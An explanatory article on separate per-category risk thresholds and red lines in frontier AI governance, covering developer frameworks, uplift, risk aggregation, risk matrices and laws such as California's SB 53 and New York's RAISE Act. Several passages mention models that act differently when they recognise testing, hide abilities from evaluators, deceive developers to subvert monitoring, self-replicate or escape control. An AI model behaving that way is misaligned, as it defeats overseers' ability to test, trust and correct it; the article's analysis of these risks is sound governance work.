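# Separate per-category thresholds and red lines in AI risk governance

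## What thresholds and red lines are

In AI risk governance, a threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a developer must take a specified action, such as adding protections or withholding a release. Developers and regulators usually set a separate threshold for each category of harm they track, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control over the model. A red line is a stricter limit, either a threshold that a developer or model must never cross or a kind of behaviour it must never engage in.

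When each risk category has its own thresholds, a model can cross a threshold in one category but not in another. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, sets a High threshold and a higher Critical threshold in each category. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdicts from the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Sol reaches Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It does not reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up or automate AI research, but its companion model, GPT-6.2 Astra, does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) bases these verdicts on separate sets of evaluations for High biological capability, Critical biological capability, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

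### Risk and its stand-ins

The aim is to limit risk, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as safety engineers usually do, as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) A lower likelihood can offset a higher severity. Suppose one model has a 10% chance per year of causing a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, and another has a 0.1% chance per year of causing one that costs $100 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year in both cases, so both models would get the same result under a limit on expected damage. Setting a maximum likelihood for each level of severity makes it possible to distinguish them. If the maximum is 20% per year for the $1 billion attack and 0.01% for the $100 billion attack, the first model passes and the second fails.

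A risk threshold sets such a limit explicitly, and older industries have had them for decades. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should stay at or below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, with neither label applying in between. For AI, a risk threshold might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI developers did not appear to have clear limits of this kind.

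Developers had capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a stand-in for risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A compute threshold, which is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, is one step further removed from harm. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk and its provider takes on heavier duties.

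Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less compute than people used to think necessary, so a fixed line misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones. Compute is at best a first filter, a view Koessler and colleagues share. Risk itself is what people want to know, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. An airline regulator has records of past failures and understands how aircraft fail, whereas AI has little history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and causes harm through what many different people choose to do with it. Capabilities fall between compute and risk. Developers can test for them, and they are more closely tied to harm than compute is, which is largely why they became the usual choice.

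Capability is an imperfect stand-in for risk, because risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a certain weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds 0.2 expected successes a year. If fifty groups try, it adds one. The added risk is five times as large, but the model and its score on any capability test are the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and leave out outside factors such as who is trying to do what. Safeguards then become hard to justify or calibrate, because nothing ties them to a concrete accident or attack. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in a test of model performance.

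Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A developer would first set a risk threshold, then build a risk model, which maps the paths from the AI system to the harm. It would use the model to work out the capability at which risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Day-to-day decisions would then rest mainly on the capability threshold. The risk model still requires an unreliable estimate, but the developer would make it before a finished system is waiting for release. Koessler and colleagues also argue that risk thresholds guard against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. They would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, partly because a strict numerical rule gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

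### How a developer tells where a model stands

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In its 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, describes the biological evaluations Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These included a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge, tests of whether the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and trials of how much it helped novices.

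The novice trials measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. In the example of the ten groups, uplift was two percentage points. The figure depends on what the model is compared with. A new model may add two points compared with a world without AI, but perhaps only 0.2 compared with a rival's model already on the market. If a threshold allows one extra point and each model is compared with the last, ten successive models could each add 0.2 points without crossing it, even though together they add two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this problem "risk creep" and finds that companies deal with it differently. Anthropic measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared its models with the tools available at the time. A fixed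 baseline prevents risk creep, but a company that keeps to one may be bound by limits that its competitors ignore.

Evaluations also underestimate dangerous capabilities more often than they overestimate them. A model that passes a test for a dangerous capability has it, but one that fails may have it too if the testers didn't find the right prompts and tools to draw it out. For this reason, seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor.

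A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a measured result and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on some set of tasks, the test may understate the true rate by 8 points, and the model could gain another 5 points from better tools before the next test. The developer should then act at a measured 37%. A developer can also leave a margin by treating a model as over the threshold until tests can rule that out. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

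### Safeguards and red lines

Everything so far concerns inherent risk, the risk before safeguards. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards such as output filters, restricted access or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If a model's inherent risk is a 2% chance of some catastrophe per year and the safeguards stop 95% of the ways it could happen, residual risk is 0.1%. If they actually stop only 80%, residual risk is 0.4%, four times as high, and no test of the model's capabilities would reveal the difference.

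Many developers use two kinds of threshold in sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum's longer report describes. The first is a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The second is a judgement of whether the residual risk is low enough to deploy the model or train it further. Sol could therefore reach Critical in cybersecurity and still go on sale.

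The name of a level thus doesn't reliably show whether it is a red line. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Both levels are thresholds that call for more safeguards, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as released at Critical with strengthened protections. Meta, by contrast, committed to stopping development if a model reached Meta's critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

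Even Meta's rule is conditional, like most of what people call red lines in this field. These rules forbid developers to go ahead when the residual risk is too high. An unconditional red line on a capability would be much harder to keep, because a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. To be sure of never crossing such a line, the developer would have to test throughout training and stop well short of it. Red lines on behaviour are easier to state. For example, a rule might forbid a model to copy itself to outside servers, regardless of the estimated risk.

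### From the first frameworks to Seoul

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the international summit that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December.

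At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it set them, and to give examples of intolerable situations. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could keep them there, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed these limits as "red lines" in the UK government's press release on the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. A day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work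 on shared thresholds of their own. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they singled out the capabilities of helping non-state actors towards chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

The Commitments set no figure for intolerable risk and leave companies to define their own thresholds, which they may base on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%,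 three times the median. California's Senate Bill 53 builds on these frameworks by requiring large developers to publish one that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

### Three decisions

Setting a separate threshold for each category of harm lets a developer fit its safeguards to the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes protections tailored to models at the High level in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry but below it in self-improvement. The developer also doesn't have to put biology and hacking scores on a common scale, which capability tests do not supply. However, a harm that fits none of the categories triggers no safeguards.

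Once there are several limits, somebody has to decide how to make them equally strict. A threshold's stringency is the amount of risk it allows. The High thresholds in biology and cybersecurity may allow different amounts of risk despite sharing a name. Outsiders cannot compare the risk allowed by two capability thresholds when neither specifies the likelihood or severity of harm.

Per-category limits leave open whether to judge the total risk as well. If a model has three independent categories of risk, each just under a limit of a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is just under 3% (1 − 0.99³), even though the model is within every limit. A developer that only compares each category with its own limit never judges whether that 3% is acceptable. For the AI systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires that both the residual risk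 from each hazard and the overall residual risk be judged acceptable.

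## Deciding between one overall limit and several separate ones

The alternative to a threshold for each harm category is one limit on overall risk. A developer would estimate the harm from every category in a common unit, add up the estimates and compare the total with the limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the estimates. For each route of attack, expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the probability of success, multiplied by the harm per success. The model's contribution is the difference between expected harm with the model and without it. If criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and take $5 million each time, expected annual harm is $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $225 million,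 so the model adds $125 million.

Frontier AI developers do not add their risks together. Ziosi and colleagues call the assessment of overall risk in frontier AI "underdeveloped" because developers' frameworks decide on one risk at a time and often give no rule for judging the risks together. There are good reasons to work category by category, but some of them justify only measuring each risk separately, which developers can also do under a single overall limit.

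### Unequal uncertainty

People understand some of these risks far better than others. Suppose experts estimate that a model will cause 1 to 3 units of cyber harm a year and 0.01 to 100 units of biological harm, with each tenfold step in the biological range equally likely, so that 0.01 to 0.1 is as likely as 10 to 100. If the limit on total harm is 10 units and cyber harm is 3, the model breaches the limit when biological harm exceeds 7, which has a 29% chance of happening. If the developer cut cyber harm by two-thirds, to 1 unit, biological harm would have to exceed 9, and the chance of a breach would fall only to 26%.

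Whether the model passes also depends on how the developer summarises the biological range. The median is 1, so with cyber harm at 2 the total is 3, well within the limit. The mean is almost 11, because a few very high values raise it, and the total is then about 13, which is over the limit. If the experts lower their worst-case guess, the top of the range, from 100 to 10, the total based on the mean falls to 3.4 and the model passes.

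Real estimates for cyber and biological attacks differ in a similar way. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The range is tenfold, but the estimate rests on victim surveys and security spending, and new data can correct it. For biological attacks they find no defensible number. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that their frequency is effectively zero, nobody has observed the probability of completing one with a model's help, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. They describe the difference from cyber as "one of kind, not degree". Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note more generally that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range,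 when a threshold needs a specific value.

However, the uncertainty comes from the estimate of biological harm, not from adding the estimates. If biological harm might be 100, total exposure might be 103, and a developer that reports "1 to 103" is being accurate. A separate limit of 8 on biological harm would be just as hard to apply as the overall limit of 10. Separate limits do keep the uncertainty about biology out of the cyber decision, where a limit of 2 could still trigger action. For biology, the developer needs a trigger that does not require an estimate of harm, which is one reason to use a capability threshold there.

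### Different tests and different safeguards

The evidence differs in form as well as quality. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues rely on a test in which a model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not finish in any of its ten attempts. Two models released that April did finish, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

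No biological test serves the same purpose. Models score so high on some question sets about planning an attack that these sets no longer distinguish one model from the next. Anthropic's trials with human participants come close to covering the full path to a weapon, but outsiders cannot repeat them, and their results are noisy. Measured uplift rose from 1.82 times to 1.97 times between two Claude models, and Anthropic then judged the next model slightly less helpful. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold without trying to estimate harm. A model reaches it by making AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months.

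Six network takeovers in ten, 1.97 times the score on a laboratory protocol and a fivefold speed-up have no common unit. But using different methods does not by itself rule out a total. An insurer can add fire losses to flood losses, although different specialists assess them, because both are measured in money. The AI tests do not measure harm, so a risk model has to cover the steps from test result to harm. Virologists and security researchers would still work separately under an overall limit, as the insurer's specialists do.

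A more practical reason for separate limits is that they help developers choose safeguards. Suppose a model's total is 12 against a limit of 10, made up of 2 units of cyber harm and 10 of biological harm. Halving the cyber harm lowers the total to 11, still over the limit, while halving the biological harm lowers it to 7. The developer needs the breakdown to know where to act, and a trigger for each category lets it prepare the right filters, staff and restrictions in advance.

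Risk can also be broken down by category under a single limit. Under the simplest kind of risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues describe, a company may choose any safety measures that bring the risk below the limit. A limit on total risk would also let the company choose which categories to reduce, so it could start with the cheapest reductions.

Some safeguards reduce risk in more than one category. Identity checks on customers, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and protection of the model's weights reduce both cyber and biological misuse. Suppose better protection of the weights prevents 1.5 units of harm in each category, and its cost is justified if it prevents at least 2 units. The cyber and biology teams would each reject it if they counted only the harm in their own category, even though it is worthwhile for the company because it prevents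 3 units in total. A company with separate thresholds can miss this unless somebody looks at the categories together.

### What an outsider can check

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for cyberattacks that an outsider could largely check. A model would need stronger safeguards once testers can show that its rate of full takeovers on the simulated network is above zero, with a fixed test set-up and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). An independent laboratory with access to the model could repeat the test. The trigger would remain valid even if the dollar estimates of harm were wrong.

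Checking a total in dollars is much harder. Anterola and colleagues had to assume how many attacks a model would add, how many would succeed and how much each form of restricted access would reduce the harm, and they present these figures as illustrative. An outsider who cannot check the biological part of a total cannot check the total either, however good the cyber part is.

A separate threshold is not necessarily checkable, though. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote of the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Companies also often rely on private tests. Even for cyberattacks, outsiders can measure the capability but need special access to find out how often people evade identity checks or monitoring. A threshold is checkable when it has a defined test with a defined result. Separate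 thresholds help because one category can have such a test before the others do.

### Letting one risk pay for another

A limit on the sum of several risks allows a fall in one to offset a rise in another. If cyber harm falls from 6 to 2 and biological harm rises from 3 to 6, the total falls from 9 to 8, so the model stays within a limit of 10. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), which reproduces the international standard IEC 31010, lists this kind of exchange among the criteria for accepting risk, under the name "globally at least equivalent". The risk from one source may increase if the organisation can demonstrate that risks from other sources have fallen by at least as much. For example, a railway could meet this criterion if its faster trains added 0.2 expected deaths a year but rebuilding a level crossing prevented 0.3.

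The railway can count both figures in deaths and has accident records for both. An AI developer would have to demonstrate that a measured fall in fraud outweighs a rise in biological risk that nobody can measure. With the ranges used earlier, no cut in cyber harm could be shown to outweigh that rise, because it could save at most 3 units and the biological harm might be 100. The principle requires a demonstration, so at present it would block most offsets between these two categories.

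Offsets within one category are easier to defend. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm, before counting any help AI gives defenders. About $49.7 billion of that comes from high-volume crime such as phishing. If defensive AI offset half of the harm from high-volume crime, the total would fall to about $43.1 billion. The figures are illustrative, but the gains and losses are measured in the same unit and fall on much the same people.

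Some people would reject letting a lower risk in one category offset a higher risk in another, even if the estimates were certain. The people protected from fraud may not be the ones exposed to an epidemic. Risks with equal expected harm can also differ in severity, so a society might reasonably refuse to accept a small chance of an unrecoverable loss in order to avoid many recoverable ones.

Refusing all offsets also has a drawback, because one model can fail while a more harmful one passes. Suppose each category has a limit of 5. A model that causes 5.1 units of cyber harm and 0.1 of biological harm fails with a total of 5.2, while a model that causes 4.9 of each passes with 9.8, almost twice as much harm. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Setting separate limits without offsets implies that it should, whereas limiting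 only the total implies that it need not.

### What separate limits miss

The second model shows why the total matters. People bear all of a model's risks at once, and meeting the limit in every category does not help someone the model harms.

Small harms are especially easy to miss. In the cyber estimate, high-volume crime accounts for 73% of the added cost, but hardly any single incident comes near the $1 billion that makes a risk catastrophic under California's Senate Bill 53. A threshold that covers only single disasters would therefore exclude most of the estimated harm. The 73% depends partly on how Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion baseline, so it illustrates the kind of harm such a threshold could miss but doesn't establish the amount.

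How a developer divides up its risks can produce the same result. If the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year in each category, a category at 3% fails, but the same risk passes if the developer splits it into four categories at 0.75% each. Standards Malaysia describes this problem in risk ratings, noting that the more finely an organisation describes its risks, the more scenarios it records and the less likely each one appears. It advises anyone setting a tolerable likelihood for a severe outcome to remember that several risks can lead to that outcome. If people will accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and five independent categories could cause it, an equal split leaves each category about 0.2%.

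Separate limits can also conceal different standards. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers may unknowingly set capability thresholds at different levels of risk, and so spend too much on safety in one category and too little in another. Using the same number for each category does not necessarily solve this. An illustrative table in *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, gives biological weapons and cyberattacks the same acceptable likelihood, 1 in 100,000, but the biological entry describes a major risk to global security and the cyber entry a major risk to national security. If the global harm is worse, the biological limit allows more expected harm. Measuring both harms in a common unit would expose the difference. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies could get that benefit by estimating risk, without setting any risk threshold.

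A category can also have no limit. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, its scaling policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the model's results on the simulated network triggered nothing under that policy. The same month, OpenAI classed the weaker GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. A limit on overall risk would have covered Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities if somebody had included them in the risk estimate.

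A total introduces its own errors. Raman and colleagues point out that categories overlap, since somebody might use a highly autonomous model in a cyberattack. Simple addition could count that attack twice. It also doesn't account for whether the harms tend to happen together, and Standards Malaysia warns that ignoring such links when adding up risks can mislead badly. A developer can still estimate a rough total and report it as a range, while using separate triggers to decide when to act. That would at least show when several categories are close to their limits.

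### Why scores do not solve the problem

A developer without good estimates may be tempted to score each risk and combine the scores. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. It lets people place a biological attack and bank fraud on the same chart without estimating either precisely.

A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. A simple matrix might count likelihood as high above 10% a year and severity as high above 100 deaths, then rate a risk low if neither is high and medium if only one is. A 9% annual chance of 90 deaths would rate low, although it means 8.1 expected deaths a year, while an 11% chance of 5 deaths would rate medium, although it means only 0.55. The first risk would also get the same rating as a 0.1% chance of one death, which means about 8,000 times fewer expected deaths.

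Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such failures are common. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Two users may give the same risk opposite ratings, because placing an uncertain harm in a severity band takes judgement. Cox found that when frequent hazards are mild and rare hazards are severe, matrices can be "worse than useless" and lead to decisions worse than random ones. Frequent online fraud and rare biological attacks fit that pattern.

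Combining the ratings makes the problem worse because, as Standards Malaysia notes, they rank risks without showing how far apart they are, so nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. The same is true of labels such as High and Critical in AI frameworks. Replacing the words with numbers only makes the result look more exact. Ziosi and colleagues, citing Cox, warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

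Cox's results are a reason not to build an overall limit out of ratings, but this criticism does not apply to every total. People can add estimates of expected deaths or dollars, if given with ranges that reflect the real uncertainty, because the differences between those numbers are meaningful.

### Whether the harms are comparable at all

Critics of a single number may mean that some harms have no common scale, so a total would be meaningless even if people knew every probability. Or they may mean that the harms are comparable but nobody can yet measure them well enough. Ziosi and colleagues touch on both claims, writing that economic damage, physical injury, loss of trust and violations of rights "may seem incommensurable" and that people can quantify some of these risks much better than others.

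Comparing cyberattacks with biological weapons is mostly a measurement problem. Both can kill people and destroy property, and governments already weigh deaths against money when they decide what to spend on safety. Anterola and colleagues express biological harm in casualties but note that a standard value for preventing a death would convert it into dollars. Senate Bill 53 covers both harm to more than 50 people and damage above $1 billion. Treating 50 deaths and $1 billion as equally serious would value a death at $20 million. People could dispute that figure and still accept that some exchange rate exists.

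The first claim is more plausible for discrimination, lost privacy or weakened democratic institutions. Standards Malaysia suggests that a measure of utility, or how much people value different outcomes, can sometimes put unlike consequences on one scale. But a better survey would not help if a person thinks that no sum of money makes up for a violated right. For such harms, a separate limit expresses a judgement about what nobody may trade away.

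### What better data would change

Better measurement would remove the problem in the worked example. If experts could narrow their estimate of biological harm from a range of 0.01 to 100 to a range of 1 to 3, cyber harm would count equally in the total, and it would be clear whether the total exceeded a limit of 10. Better measurement would also remove the objection that the test results lack a common unit, although specialists would still carry out the tests separately.

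In biology this could take a long time. Ordinary accident records improve as accidents happen, but it would be unacceptable to wait for enough biological attacks to learn from. Trials of each stage and structured questioning of experts can narrow the ranges, but Anterola and colleagues point out that such estimates can't be validated against attacks that have never happened.

More precise risk measurement would make outside checking easier, but some difficulty would remain because a developer will usually know more about its model and safeguards than an outsider does. Better measurement would not reduce the need for different safeguards, because a filter for biology does not stop a network intrusion.

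Better data would make the dispute over offsets more pressing. Developers can rarely show that a fall in cyber risk makes up for a rise in biological risk, so regulators can refuse the offset for lack of evidence alone. If developers could show this, regulators would have to decide whether to allow such offsets at all.

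## Choosing the harm categories

People choose harm categories either by working back from the catastrophes they want to prevent or by starting with capabilities that look dangerous. Meta works backwards. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, it defines catastrophic outcomes, maps the causal pathways that could lead to them, and looks for threat scenarios that could complete a pathway. Google DeepMind starts with the capabilities that are most likely to lead to severe harm according to "early research", and describes no formal method for finding them. Working backwards makes a list easier to check, because anyone who finds another pathway to the same catastrophe has found a gap in the list.

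### What makes a good list

Two dangers belong in separate categories if they lead to harm by different causal paths and require different tests and safeguards. Biological weapons and cyberattacks differ in all these ways. Biological and chemical weapons have more in common, and identity checks on customers could hinder both. But a model that can help someone grow a virus may be useless for making a nerve agent, so each needs its own test. Nuclear weapons differ again, because the main obstacle is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model cannot supply. A developer that puts all of these in one CBRN category should still test them separately and base its safeguards on the worst result. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) gives biological weapons their own category.

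Some scenarios fit two categories. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe through cyberattacks that people direct, a 0.5% chance of causing one by escaping human control without attacking any network, and a 0.6% chance of causing one through a cyberattack that it launches itself. The total is about 1.6%. If the developer counts the last scenario under both cyberattacks and loss of control, each category comes to 1.1% and adding them gives 2.2%. If a separate team assesses each category and assumes that the other team is covering the last scenario, both report 0.5% and neither counts the largest of the three risks.

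Leaving a scenario out of every category is a worse mistake than counting it in two, because a scenario that no category covers triggers no safeguards. When categories serve only as triggers, double counting does little harm, since the scenario triggers both sets of safeguards and may well need both. Before adding the categories together, the developer can avoid double counting by assigning each scenario to the category whose safeguards would do most to stop it.

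### California's three routes and one severity figure

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk first by outcome. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

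Because the severity figure is the same for every route, a developer cannot count a billion-dollar loss as "catastrophic" in cybersecurity but require a million deaths in biology. But the law sets no figure for likelihood. A developer might treat a 1% annual chance of a catastrophic incident as material for cyberattacks and a 0.01% chance as material for biological weapons. Its threshold for biological weapons would then be a hundred times stricter, although both thresholds refer to the same severity.

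The 50-person figure was a political choice. An earlier California State Assembly analysis put it at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion for property. Halving the number of people while leaving the money unchanged doubled the implied value of each casualty. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a later draft federal law that uses the same figure and would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake.

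An incident has to meet the severity figure and also fit the description of a route, so some serious incidents are not covered. If a model running a chemical plant makes an error and the leak kills 60 people, the incident meets the severity figure but fits no route, because the model has not helped to build a weapon, committed murder or escaped control. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital network, the attack falls outside the second route as long as they supervise each step. The law also leaves out some harms on purpose. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that it focuses on catastrophe rather than on more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

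New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same concept of catastrophic risk. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Act sets a much lower bar for reporting incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists loss of control that causes a single death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident. Deception also counts, even if nobody is hurt, when a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according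 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A regulator can therefore learn about smaller failures before a similar one kills 50 people.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

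### A federal hazard scale

In California and New York, developers still write their own thresholds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would have the federal government set them instead. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards required at each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk.

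The proposal models its scale on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Both are easier to apply than an AI scale would be. The nuclear categories rank facilities by how far the consequences of an accident could spread, and inspectors can work from the amount of radioactive material on site. No similar quantity exists for an AI model. The agencies would have to decide how levels in cybersecurity correspond to levels in weapons, and the proposal gives no method for doing so. The proposal limits the examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions, so harms such as discrimination would need another regulator.

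The three categories are now fairly standard. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds a fourth, harmful manipulation. Loss of control gained official acceptance most recently, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that it appears in the California law, a US Senate bill, the EU Code and some companies' policies.

### Two Chinese lists

China's main official list is organized differently, by where risks arise. It appears in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from National Technical Committee 260, the country's cybersecurity standards body. Inherent risks come from the technology, including its models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks come from its use, for example in software agents, robots and cyberattacks. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to the loss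 of human control. The list is far longer than the American ones and includes false outputs, biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and foreign restrictions on chip supplies.

This arrangement helps to assign responsibility, since the framework has separate guidelines for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. It is less suited to setting thresholds, because one danger can appear in several categories. The framework puts models that seize system permissions without authorisation or deceive their evaluators under inherent risks, autonomous cyberattacks under application risks, and escape from human control under derivative risks. A model that breaks out of a test environment and attacks an outside system could belong to all three. The framework grades risks by the AI's setting, capability and scale of use. Scale of use is a sensible addition, because the same flaw does more harm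 in a product with a hundred million users than in one with a thousand.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published in 2025, is closer to Western company policies. Its four main categories are misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, so it covers the chemical plant case that the California law misses. A model that crosses the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A model that crosses the red line, which marks intolerable risk, should not be developed further or deployed. Tests based on the framework cover seven narrower areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models. The two lines give a developer time to prepare only if the yellow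 line is far enough below the red one. If models improve by 10 points between tests and the lines are 8 points apart, a model can go from below yellow to above red without a warning.

### Red lines and whether anyone could test them

Some statements set no levels and instead list what no AI system should do. The best-known early example came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines.

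| What no AI system should do | How testers could look for a breach |
|---|---|
| Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Put the model on an isolated computer and see whether it can make a working copy or a better model |
| Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Record attempts to gain access, money or permissions, then judge which are undue |
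| Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons | Measure uplift in trials, then decide how much is substantial |
| Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Measure break-ins on a simulated network, then estimate the losses on a real one |
| Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Look for models that hide abilities, knowing that the most successful would pass |

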